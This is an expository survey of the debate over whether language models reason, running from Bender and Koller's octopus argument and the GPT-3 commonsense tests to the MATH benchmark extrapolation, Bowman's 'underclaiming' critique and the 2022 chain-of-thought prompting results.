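# Whether language models reason, and whether their ability was underestimated: the evidence from 2020 to 2026

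## What it means to say that a language model reasons

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next piece of whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Since about 2020 researchers have disagreed over whether these models can reason. In 2020 and 2021 many thought they could not. By late 2026 language models had solved open problems in mathematics, and researchers disagreed mostly about what happens inside the models as they produce an answer. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "reason", which researchers use to mean different things.

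### How a language model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), gives the example of a language model continuing the text "So long and thanks for". The network assigns a probability to every possible next word, including 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". The system then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds "all" to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. Everything the model writes therefore becomes part of its later input, so a number it has written is as available to it as the words the user typed.

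Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but a twelve-word German title that Jurafsky and Martin use as an example splits into 27 tokens.

A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input to the probabilities for the next token. The text enters as numbers and goes through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions. What the layers compute depends on numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

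A model trained this way answers questions because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" the likely next word is "Charles", and after that "Darwin". Nothing in the procedure refers to answering questions, let alone reasoning. A model with only this training is called a base model. Companies usually train it further to follow instructions, and since 2024 they have also trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (a series of intermediate steps) before they answer.

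### Benchmarks and contamination

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Models are trained on much of the public internet, which may include the test problems. This overlap is called contamination, and it can let a model score well by recalling answers instead of solving the problems.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a test by the programmer Horace He, who gave OpenAI's GPT-4 twenty coding problems from one collection. GPT-4 solved all ten published before 2021, when its training data ended, and none of the ten published later. The sample is small, but the result is hard to explain unless the older solutions, or something close to them, were in the training data. Test designers usually guard against this by keeping the problems private. *Measuring Progress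 Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends doing so and also varying the format, because quirks of a single format can raise or lower a score.

### Four claims in one word

Names can make a system look more capable than anyone has shown it to be. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticized researchers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". Such a researcher, McDermott wrote, is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott advised calling the program part "G0034" instead and seeing whether anybody could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes the passage and extends the warning to the names of benchmarks. After programs outscored people on the "General Language Understanding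 Evaluation", a headline announced that a Microsoft model had outperformed humans in natural-language understanding, although the benchmark tested only a very limited version of that ability.

Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* applies McDermott's point to the terms "reasoning models" and "thinking tokens". The point applies equally to dismissive names such as "autocomplete", which describes the task a model was trained on but not the kind of computation the training produced.

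With the name set aside, "this model reasons" can mean at least four things, in order of increasing strength:

1. The model gives right answers to problems that people solve by reasoning.
2. It does so on new problems, whatever their wording.
3. It gets there by a computation in which intermediate results cause the answer.
4. That computation resembles human reasoning.

Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 29 of them. How many rolls are left? Most people would work out that there were 48 rolls, subtract 29 and get 19.

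Claim 1 requires only that the model answers 19 and does about as well on a few hundred similar problems. Benchmarks normally measure this, and a good score by itself is weak evidence for anything further. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 lecture by Mitchell, illustrates this with Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. In 1904 an official German inquiry found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later showed that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been reading people's expressions to learn when to stop tapping.

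Testing claim 2 requires problems that the model cannot have seen. The tester can change the numbers, turn the rolls into bricks, or mention the age of the oven, which has no bearing on the answer. New numbers alone largely rule out memorized answers. There are about 729 trillion ways to fill the three places in the baker's problem with five-digit numbers, and Llama 3.1 was trained on some 15 trillion tokens, so its training text could have held only a small fraction of the answers. But a model could still pass with the crude trick of multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third. To detect this, the tester has to change the structure of the problem. If two of the full trays fall on the floor before the baker sells 29 rolls, 3 rolls are left, and the trick gives the wrong answer.

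A sceptic can still reply that the altered problem resembles thousands of others in the training data. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls it "approximate retrieval" when a model pieces an answer together from similar questions and answers without having the general ability. Novelty is a matter of degree, so the useful measurement is how much a problem can differ from familiar ones before accuracy drops.

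For claim 3 to be true, the number 48 must appear somewhere in the computation, and the answer must causally depend on it. Suppose the model writes "6 × 8 = 48" before it answers. An experimenter can change the 48 to 50 and let the model continue. If the answer changes from 19 to 21, it depended on the written figure. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of test: changing a step that ought to matter should change the answer in a predictable way, and if it does not, the written steps are weak evidence about the computation. An answer that stays at 19 does not prove that the model ignored the written step, since it may have corrected the error. When the model writes no steps, the experimenter has to find a pattern of activity inside the network that represents 48, alter it, and see whether the answer changes. More correct answers cannot replace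 such experiments, though they can make some rival explanations less likely.

Testing claim 4 requires comparing the model with people, who solve the same problem in different ways. One person might never calculate 48, and instead reason that the baker has sold three full trays and five more rolls, which leaves three trays less five rolls, or 24 − 5 = 19. The evidence would have to be a pattern that models and people share, such as making the same mistakes or finding the same versions of the problem hard.

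The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that a model can fail claim 4 and still have the ability in question. They hold that a network that has learned a general method of addition is competent at addition even if no human adds that way, and they call the opposite view "mechanistic chauvinism". Mitchell gives the resemblance more weight because people need to know how far a model's understanding matches their own in order to predict how its abilities will carry over to new situations. The two positions are compatible, since a general method can still surprise the people who rely on it.

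### Reasoning as search

Published definitions of reasoning correspond to different claims on this list. Burnell and colleagues define it as the ability to draw valid conclusions and make inferences by applying logical principles, and state that their scheme covers what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. By that definition, a system reasons if it reaches sound conclusions on varied, held-out problems, which corresponds to claims 1 and 2. Mitchell's essay on language models treats reasoning as an umbrella term for deduction, analogy, common sense and other systematic ways of solving problems. It adds that reasoning typically involves abstraction. For example, someone who can reason about addition can do any sum, not just 23 + 37.

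Nwadike and colleagues want more. They define reasoning as a search that leads from the concepts in the input to those in the output through a chain of intermediate ones. In their formal version the system starts from an input $x$ and passes through a series of states,

$$s_1 = f_1(x),\quad s_2 = f_2(s_1),\quad \ldots,\quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1}),$$

and it halts at the first state that satisfies a stopping condition $H(x, s_k) = 1$. Having several steps does not make a process a search. The choice of the next step $f_t$ and the moment of stopping must both depend on the intermediate states.

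A number puzzle shows the difference. The solver starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until reaching 1. Starting from 8 takes three steps (4, 2, 1), and starting from 7 takes sixteen. Each operation depends on the number just reached, so nobody can write down the sequence of operations without working through the puzzle. The baker's problem is much simpler, with two operations in an order that the wording indicates. A network with enough layers could do both operations in a single forward pass, so a model could satisfy claim 3 on the baker's problem without reasoning in the sense of Nwadike and colleagues.

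Under this definition, a single forward pass can do only a limited amount of reasoning, because it has a fixed number of layers and a search can require any number of steps. Writing down the intermediate states gets around this limit, since each new token brings another forward pass that can use the text so far. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result for an idealized version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models: if it may write $t(n)$ tokens on an input of length $n$, it can simulate any computation of $t(n)$ steps. They accept that reasoning can also happen internally. Their case for written steps is mostly practical, since outsiders can inspect text but usually have no access to the internal states of the leading models.

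They contrast reasoning with two other ways of getting a right answer. Memorization means reproducing a sequence of tokens from the training data almost exactly, and it typically fails when the wording changes more than slightly. Comprehension, in their sense, relies on learned associations that still work when the text is paraphrased. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go, given that Sammy wants to go where the people are. A model can pick the right option by linking "people" to "populated areas", without any intermediate steps.

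Contamination can turn a test of reasoning into a test of only memorization or comprehension. If the baker's problem was in the training data, the model may have memorized "19". If the data held thousands of similar problems, comprehension may be enough to solve it. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that someone who has seen three such problems may have to reason about the fourth, whereas after ten thousand the next one can be a matter of "muscle memory".

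"Comprehension" is a broad category in this scheme. It includes networks that, after long training, learn to solve cases they have never seen. Millière and Rathkopf would count this kind of achievement as real competence if the method is general. So two researchers could agree on every detail of how a network multiplies 6 by 8 and still disagree on whether it reasons.

### Performance, competence and two kinds of underestimation

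A test records what a model did on one occasion, but the four claims are about what it can do. Cognitive scientists call these performance and competence, terms they take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The slip is a failure of performance, because the speaker knows how to conjugate "swim".

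A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student who panics can perform badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names two errors in judging a model. Anthropomorphism is reading human tendencies too easily into what the model does. "Anthropodenial", the primatologist Frans de Waal's word, is dismissing a capacity because it does not appear in a recognizably human form. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models guard almost exclusively against anthropomorphism.

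Any failure could be excused by claiming a hidden competence, but Firestone's two main examples show how to test such a claim. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore used a test that required no motor skill, showing babies objects resting on a surface and objects floating in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they did know something about gravity. Chimpanzees, similarly, might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. Nim still did not acquire its syntax, which made it safer to conclude that the competence was missing. With a language model, too, the researcher has to say what the obstacle is, remove it and test again.

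Removing an obstacle to an ability is sometimes hard to distinguish from supplying the ability. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system together with its built-in tools. They admit that this awkwardly gives a model credit for the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

The claim that researchers "underestimated" language models also has two senses. It can mean that a model already had an ability that the tests of the day missed, or that later models improved faster than people expected. Suppose a model from 2020 fails the baker's problem when it has to reply with a bare number. If the same model, with no further training, succeeds once it writes out its steps, the first test underestimated its ability. If it fails under every condition that anyone tries, and a model from 2022 succeeds, the critics of the 2020 model were right about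 that model, but anyone who had expected the improvement to take ten years was wrong about the pace. Evidence for the first kind of underestimation comes from a better test of the same model, and evidence for the second comes from comparing a dated forecast with a later result.

In the second sense, the best-known errors in the history of AI had been overestimates. Mitchell recalled in a 2021 paper that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, declared in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and that several car makers had promised self-driving cars for 2020. Mitchell expected the cycle of confidence and disappointment to continue.

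## Why researchers doubted it in 2020 and 2021

In 2020 and 2021, some researchers argued from principle that a network trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however large it grows. Others pointed out that the largest models of the day made absurd mistakes about everyday situations and solved almost no competition mathematics problems. A better model could overturn the second argument, but it could count against the first only if that argument also predicted how models would behave.

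### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set out the argument from principle most fully (NLU stands for natural language understanding). By "form" they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. By "meaning" they mean the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They write this relation as a set of pairs,

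$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

in which each pair $(e, i)$ joins an expression $e$ to an intent $i$ that it can evoke. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an actual window in mind. A language model's training text contains the expressions but not the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model has no way to learn which belongs to which. More text would not help, because it would only supply more expressions.

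They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good enough at finding statistical patterns to learn to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut or a rope, replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer such messages that way, and A is satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here because it cannot connect the words to the objects. They gave the same plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and one of its replies was to punch the bear and run to the store.

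Other researchers took this view seriously. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a reply to Bender and Koller, their paper won the prize for best thematic paper at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and the argument grew out of a long Twitter dispute in 2018.

The view got its slogan, "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Most of the paper concerns the harms of large language models, such as environmental costs and biased training data. Bender and colleagues also describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely the forms are to combine, with no reference to meaning. They argue that the output seems coherent because readers automatically look for a speaker's intention behind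 any text, as A did with the octopus's replies.

They also deny that the text rests on "any model of the world", on the grounds that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reason to doubt that the model has communicative intentions, but researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it has built some model of the world from the text.

### What the argument implies for tasks done in text

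Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts Bender and Koller's conclusion under their definition of meaning, but points out that it makes no prediction about tasks that take place entirely in language. Suppose a translation system has built a rich model of the world from text and uses it to interpret sentences. Under their definition, the system still works without meaning because it built that model only from text, and this would be true even if it translated perfectly. Similarly, a model can answer the baker's problem in the previous section correctly with 19 whether or not it has any connection to actual rolls.

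Bender and Koller come close to conceding this when they discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and the surprising consequence would be that accurate translation does not require understanding. Their argument is compatible with such a success, so it gives no reason to expect failure.

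However, Bender and Koller did predict failures elsewhere. They expected any system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive version of Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They also asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". Its five attempts gave seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model.

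The prediction about arithmetic was wrong. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) cites work from 2020 in which large transformers solved the vast majority of machine-generated exercises, including additions, as long as the numbers were not astronomically large. Arithmetic is a bad example for the octopus argument because written sums come with their answers. A network that has to predict the last word of many different sums, such as "Three plus five equals eight", will do better if it finds a way to add.

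Bender and Koller consider a similar objection, that a model could learn what programs do from the tests in public code, which state what a program should output for a given input. They reply that the developer would first have to equip the learner to recognize and interpret such tests. But a language model doesn't need to be specially equipped, because the expected output is part of the text it has to predict.

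Their argument is also narrower than often assumed, since it applies to systems trained only to predict text. They allow that photographs, records of successful conversations or labelled examples could supply some of the missing meaning. The argument therefore does not fully apply to chatbots that companies have trained further on human judgements.

### GPT-3 and the grape juice

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, in May 2020. That August, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of neural networks, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized it in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They gave GPT-3 the beginnings of short stories to continue. In one, you accidentally pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, cannot smell it because you have a cold, and drink it because you are thirsty. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table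 is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had you cut the door in half with a table saw. In a third, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more".

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 trials. A colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran them because OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3. He used about 80 different prompts and ran almost all of them twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable continuation and once with some randomness. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

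These totals do not show how often GPT-3 failed at common sense. Marcus and Davis had designed the prompts to be difficult. They had also tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out the ones it handled reasonably, without recording how many. They called the totals essentially meaningless. The individual failures do show that the best model of 2020 could go badly wrong about simple situations.

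Even some of those are hard to judge, because GPT-3's task was to continue a text. A story that mentions a strange mixture, a blocked nose and a great thirst probably ends badly, so "You are now dead" may be a passable guess about the story rather than a false belief about grape juice.

Marcus and Davis found that rewording could change the result. When they introduced the same story as a question about whether mixtures are dangerous and offered two options, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". An optimist would say that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along. They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, and that the problem was GPT-3's grasp of what words mean. The example is weak evidence for either side, because guessing between two options would be right half the time. Their point about wording is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but a model can have an ability and still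 use it unreliably.

The forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* describes a more favourable trial, which used questions from an earlier critique by Marcus. The prompt presented them as part of a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. GPT-3 handled all of them well, including how many cookies are on two plates with one cookie each. The questions differed from those in the magazine, so the two trials do not contradict each other. But they suggest that the framing of a question mattered a great deal, and that the published failures came from an unhelpful framing.

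Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander reran six of the failures reported in the magazine on a newer GPT-3 and got four correct answers, one doubtful one and one wrong one. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that someone who retests only failures can find improvement but never deterioration. They ran 80 prompts and counted 40 successes, or 50 percent, against 45 percent in 2020. Some answers had got worse. For a prompt in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had answered "seven" in 2020 but now gave "5".

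The objection to Alexander's method is sound, but Davis and Marcus's own comparison is not very informative. A five-point difference between such small samples could easily be chance. The grading was also strict. One answer about a diner with soup and no spoon failed only because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. Davis and Marcus do say that the newer model's errors were subtler and that it gave far fewer bizarre answers, but their percentages barely reflect this improvement.

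### Competition mathematics and the model with $10^{35}$ parameters

Sceptics had stronger evidence from mathematics, where answers are right or wrong and models scored very low. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions in a benchmark called MATH. To solve a problem, a model has to give a final answer that matches the correct one. One of the easier problems asks how many different groups of two marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. He can choose two yellows in one way and two different colours in six ways, so the answer is 7.

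The best model, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters that had also been trained on a large collection of mathematics exercises, scored 6.9 percent. GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had not been trained on the exercises, scored 5.2 percent when given a few examples. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics scored 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent.

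They then estimated how large a model would have to be to match the student who got 40 percent. They assumed that accuracy rises by a constant amount each time the number of parameters grows tenfold. The smallest GPT-2, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4 percent, and these two GPT-2 scores are enough to reproduce their result. If $A$ is the accuracy in percent and $N$ the number of parameters, the line through them is

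$$A(N) \approx 5.4 + 1.28\,(\log_{10} N - 8).$$

Each tenfold increase in model size adds about 1.3 points. Raising the score from 5.4 to 40 would take 27 such increases, which means a model with about $10^{35}$ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and wrote that progress in mathematics would probably need new algorithms.

Other work from 2021 seemed to confirm that making models larger would not make them reason. In October OpenAI released GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, much like the baker's problem. The large models of the time still got many of them wrong. In December DeepMind described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and compared it with smaller models. Size helped a great deal with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and least with logic and mathematics.

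MATH scores rose without models reaching $10^{35}$ parameters. They began to climb in 2022, when models started to benefit from writing out their steps. In December 2024, *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) reported MATH scores of 90.0 percent for o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and 86.5 percent for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It described MATH and GSM8K as saturated or nearly so, meaning that the best models' scores are too high to distinguish between them. Some of the rise may be due to contamination, since the problems and solutions have been online for years. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved only 9.6 percent of the hardest problems in HARP's own collection. But o1-mini solved 41.1 percent of them, which makes it unlikely that its MATH score was mostly recall.

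The extrapolation was wrong because it varied model size and held almost everything else fixed, including how the model answered. The models in the main comparison answered immediately. When a model does this, its fixed number of layers limits what it can compute, however large it is. Writing down intermediate results gets around that limit.

When Hendrycks and colleagues had their models write a full solution before the answer, accuracy fell, so it was reasonable at the time to think that written steps didn't help. One hint to the contrary was that the models did better when given part of a correct solution, so they could use good steps but could not yet produce them. Hendrycks and colleagues named closing this gap as a direction for research.

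Their own results also showed that size was not the only thing that mattered, since the smallest GPT-2 matched a model 130 times its size after training on the extra exercises. The slope of the line came from a difference of 1.5 percentage points, or roughly 75 of the 5,000 test problems, which is very little to extend over 26 further powers of ten. They presented the figure as what would follow if the trend continued, to argue for new methods. Those methods came quickly, so the figure was a poor guide to when models would reach 40 percent.

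### Bowman's case that the field was underclaiming

Hendrycks and colleagues tested models that were current at the time, but many other negative claims rested on older ones. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University, coined the word "underclaiming" for statements that make the best current systems look less capable than they are. He first posted his paper on it in October 2021 and revised it in March 2022.

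In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading text to the passages in a reading test, and the score of the best model they studied fell from 81 out of 100 to 39. Researchers were still citing this as a weakness of "current deep learning systems" in 2020, although newer models had by then done much better on the same test. BERT, which Google released in 2018, scored 64 on the altered passages, and XLNet, from 2019, scored 69.

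BERT in turn became outdated while researchers were still studying it. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the publication of its analysis was nearly three years. Ten papers is a small sample, and a similar check of a later conference found a gap of two years, but even two years is a long time in this field. On a common-sense test of working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a similar model from 2020, got 96 percent. A reader who knew only the papers about BERT would have underestimated what existing models could do.

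This is underestimation in the first sense of the previous section, since the better models already existed. It does not show that DeBERTa reasoned. Bender and Koller had good reason to distrust high scores. They cite a study by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao in which BERT did surprisingly well on a test of arguments, then dropped to chance when the test included negated versions of the same arguments, because it had been relying on words that hinted at the right answer. To rule out the same explanation for DeBERTa, researchers would have to run that kind of check on it, as Bowman wanted them to do.

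Bowman also objects to how researchers used adversarial test sets. To build one, people write questions while a model tries to answer them, and keep the questions it gets wrong. That model will score zero on the finished test however good it is, and similar models will score badly too. Since people disagree about some answers, one could even build a test on which a careful human scores zero. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but their scores don't measure overall ability. Bowman says *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* makes a related mistake. To support the claim that language models understand nothing, it cites results on data that other researchers had filtered with weaker models, which can distort scores by an arbitrary amount. Choosing prompts with AI Dungeon, as Marcus and Davis did, raises the same problem.

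Bowman considered hype a real problem, but he thought researchers were overcorrecting for it and warned that this could backfire. A company that can see its system working will not listen to researchers who say the system understands nothing, even when they go on to warn accurately about its harms.

When Bowman shared a draft online, one commenter agreed with his criticisms but not with the explanation that researchers were trying to combat hype. The commenter wrote that academics in many fields underclaim because they want existing methods to look bad so that their own looks better, they need an unsolved problem to justify their work, and they cite carelessly. Some of the papers Bowman criticized had cited an old failure while presenting a new method to fix it, which would make little sense as a way to combat hype. Another commenter mentioned a newly published model for ethical judgements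 whose makers advertised that it scored 91 percent and GPT-3 scored 52. With a better prompt and a few examples, GPT-3 scored about 84 percent.

Bowman largely agreed. He had discussed such motives in an earlier draft, but chose the kinder explanation partly to keep the trust of the people he was criticizing. He added that much of the field now analysed models instead of building them, so the incentive to make rivals look bad applied less clearly.

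He proposed that anyone who reports that a model failed a test should state what kind of model it was, whether much better ones existed, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it or a model like it. This remedy works whatever the motive. Marcus and Davis's trials do well on the first two points, since they named GPT-3, which was among the strongest models available. They disclosed the filtering with AI Dungeon on the page that lists their results, but not in the magazine article.

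## Written steps and the gains of 2022

In 2022, researchers at Google and the University of Tokyo found that large language models solve far more word problems if they write out their working before they answer. In most of these experiments, the researchers changed only the prompt (the text a model receives before it starts to write) and did not retrain the model.

### Reports from GPT-3 users in 2020

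Users of GPT-3 had already discovered in July 2020 that written steps helped, according to the writer Gwern in *NN Inner Monologue*. Some were using the model through OpenAI's own service and others through the game AI Dungeon. GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when they asked for the answer directly, but they could get it to solve them by setting up a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the problem step by step.

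Gwern wrote this account later, but older documents support it. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) cites several posts from 2020 in which people led GPT-3 through mathematics problems in steps. In one of them, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), Zachary Robertson tried to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. He asked it for a two-step method, prompted it again when it explained the first step badly, and then ran two copies, one to pick the first number off the list and the other to keep a running total. This worked after two retries, though GPT-3 struggled with large additions.

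A reader who tried the same opening question got a useless reply, and Robertson answered that the reader had given up too early. Another commenter suspected that the most impressive demonstrations would be those where it was hardest to see how much of the work the human was doing. That worry is fair in Robertson's example, since Robertson decided how to divide the task between the two copies. The posts show that people had the idea in 2020, but not how often it worked, because they are individual demonstrations rather than scores on a fixed set of problems.

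Reynolds and McDonell turned the idea into general advice. They pointed out that many benchmarks require the model's first word to be the answer, which leaves no room for the working a person would do on scratch paper. They suggested adding a sentence such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." In their own example, however, GPT-3 was given $f(x) = x \cdot x$ and asked for $f(f(3))$, and it correctly wrote that $f(3) = 9$ but then answered 27 instead of 81.

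### Scratchpads and worked examples

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) ran the first of the systematic tests described here. They had models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, for example, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86.

For addition, the models trained on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Models that had learned to give only the answer failed completely on numbers with nine or ten digits. Models that had learned to use the scratchpad could do some of these sums, and larger models did more. This is good evidence that the scratchpad helps a model learn a method that carries over to longer numbers, but we can learn little from it about what the models could do before the extra training.

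In a more direct test of that question, Nye and colleagues gave a model with 137 billion parameters four solved examples of evaluating a polynomial, such as $-7x^2 + 7x + 5$ at $x = 1$, and then a new one to solve. It got 8.8 percent right when the examples showed only answers and 20.1 percent when they showed each term worked out. But the scratchpad lowered accuracy when the researchers trained a model on a few hundred human-written programs and asked it to predict their output. That model got 10 percent right by answering directly and 5 percent with a scratchpad.

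A month later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced these formal layouts with ordinary sentences and did no training. The table shows their main illustration, slightly shortened.

| | Prompt without steps | Prompt with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solved example | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have now? *The answer is 11.* | The same question. *Roger started with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11.* |
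| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. How many does it have? | The same question. |
| Model's reply | The answer is 27. | It had 23 and used 20, which left 3. It bought 6, so 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

In the tests, the prompt contained eight such examples. On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems from the previous section, the score of Google's largest model, PaLM, rose from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on GSM8K's own practice problems had scored 33 percent, or 55 percent when a second model checked its solutions. PaLM did slightly better than that with only eight examples in its prompt, although it was also about three times as large as GPT-3.

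The gains were biggest on problems that need several steps and very small or negative on problems that need only one. The wording of the examples mattered less. Three people independently wrote steps for the same questions, and all three versions beat the plain prompt by a wide margin.

### "Let's think step by step"

Wei and colleagues had given the model worked examples of similar problems. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) left out the examples and put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer. After the model wrote its steps, they added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and let it finish.

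Kojima and colleagues mainly used text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They tested it on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including results they took from Wei and colleagues.

| Model and prompt | MultiArith, answer only | MultiArith, with steps | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with steps |
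|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, no examples | 17.7 | 78.7 | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| text-davinci-002, eight examples | 33.8 | 93.0 | 15.6 | 48.7 |
| PaLM, no examples | 25.5 | 66.1 | 12.5 | 43.0 |
| PaLM, eight examples | not given | not given | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 prompt sentences on MultiArith. Reynolds and McDonell's sentence about splitting the problem into steps scored 72.2 percent, so their advice worked, at least for this later model. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5 percent and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8 percent, about the same as no sentence at all. The gain therefore came from the steps, not from simply adding text to the prompt.

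Some of the other results look better than they are. One task describes a coin that several people either flip or leave alone, and asks whether it still shows heads. Written steps raised the score from 12.8 to 91.4 percent. But guessing on a yes-or-no question should give about 50 percent, so a score of 12.8 suggests that the model often failed to answer in a form that the scoring program could read. With a different phrase to introduce the answer, the score without steps was 53.8 percent, so much of the apparent gain was due to formatting. The same change of phrase raised the MultiArith score without steps only from 17.7 to 22.7 percent, so formatting explains little of the gain there.

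On a multiple-choice test of common sense, written steps lowered the score from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that it would be in a child's room, which is in a house, and answered "house" instead of "child's room", the answer in the key.

### What the earlier scores had missed

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score on MultiArith from 17.7 to 78.7 percent without changing the model's parameters. The phrase contains no arithmetic and nothing about any particular problem, so the model could already solve most of these problems, and the first test had understated its ability. Wei and colleagues conclude the same from their own results, writing that standard prompting gives only a "lower bound" on what a model can do. Millière and Rathkopf compare the model to a student who cannot solve a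 problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper.

Contamination does not explain these gains well. OpenAI published GSM8K in October 2021, and Kojima and colleagues report that the training data for text-davinci-002 ended in June of that year. In any case, a model that had memorized the final answers should have been able to give them without writing steps.

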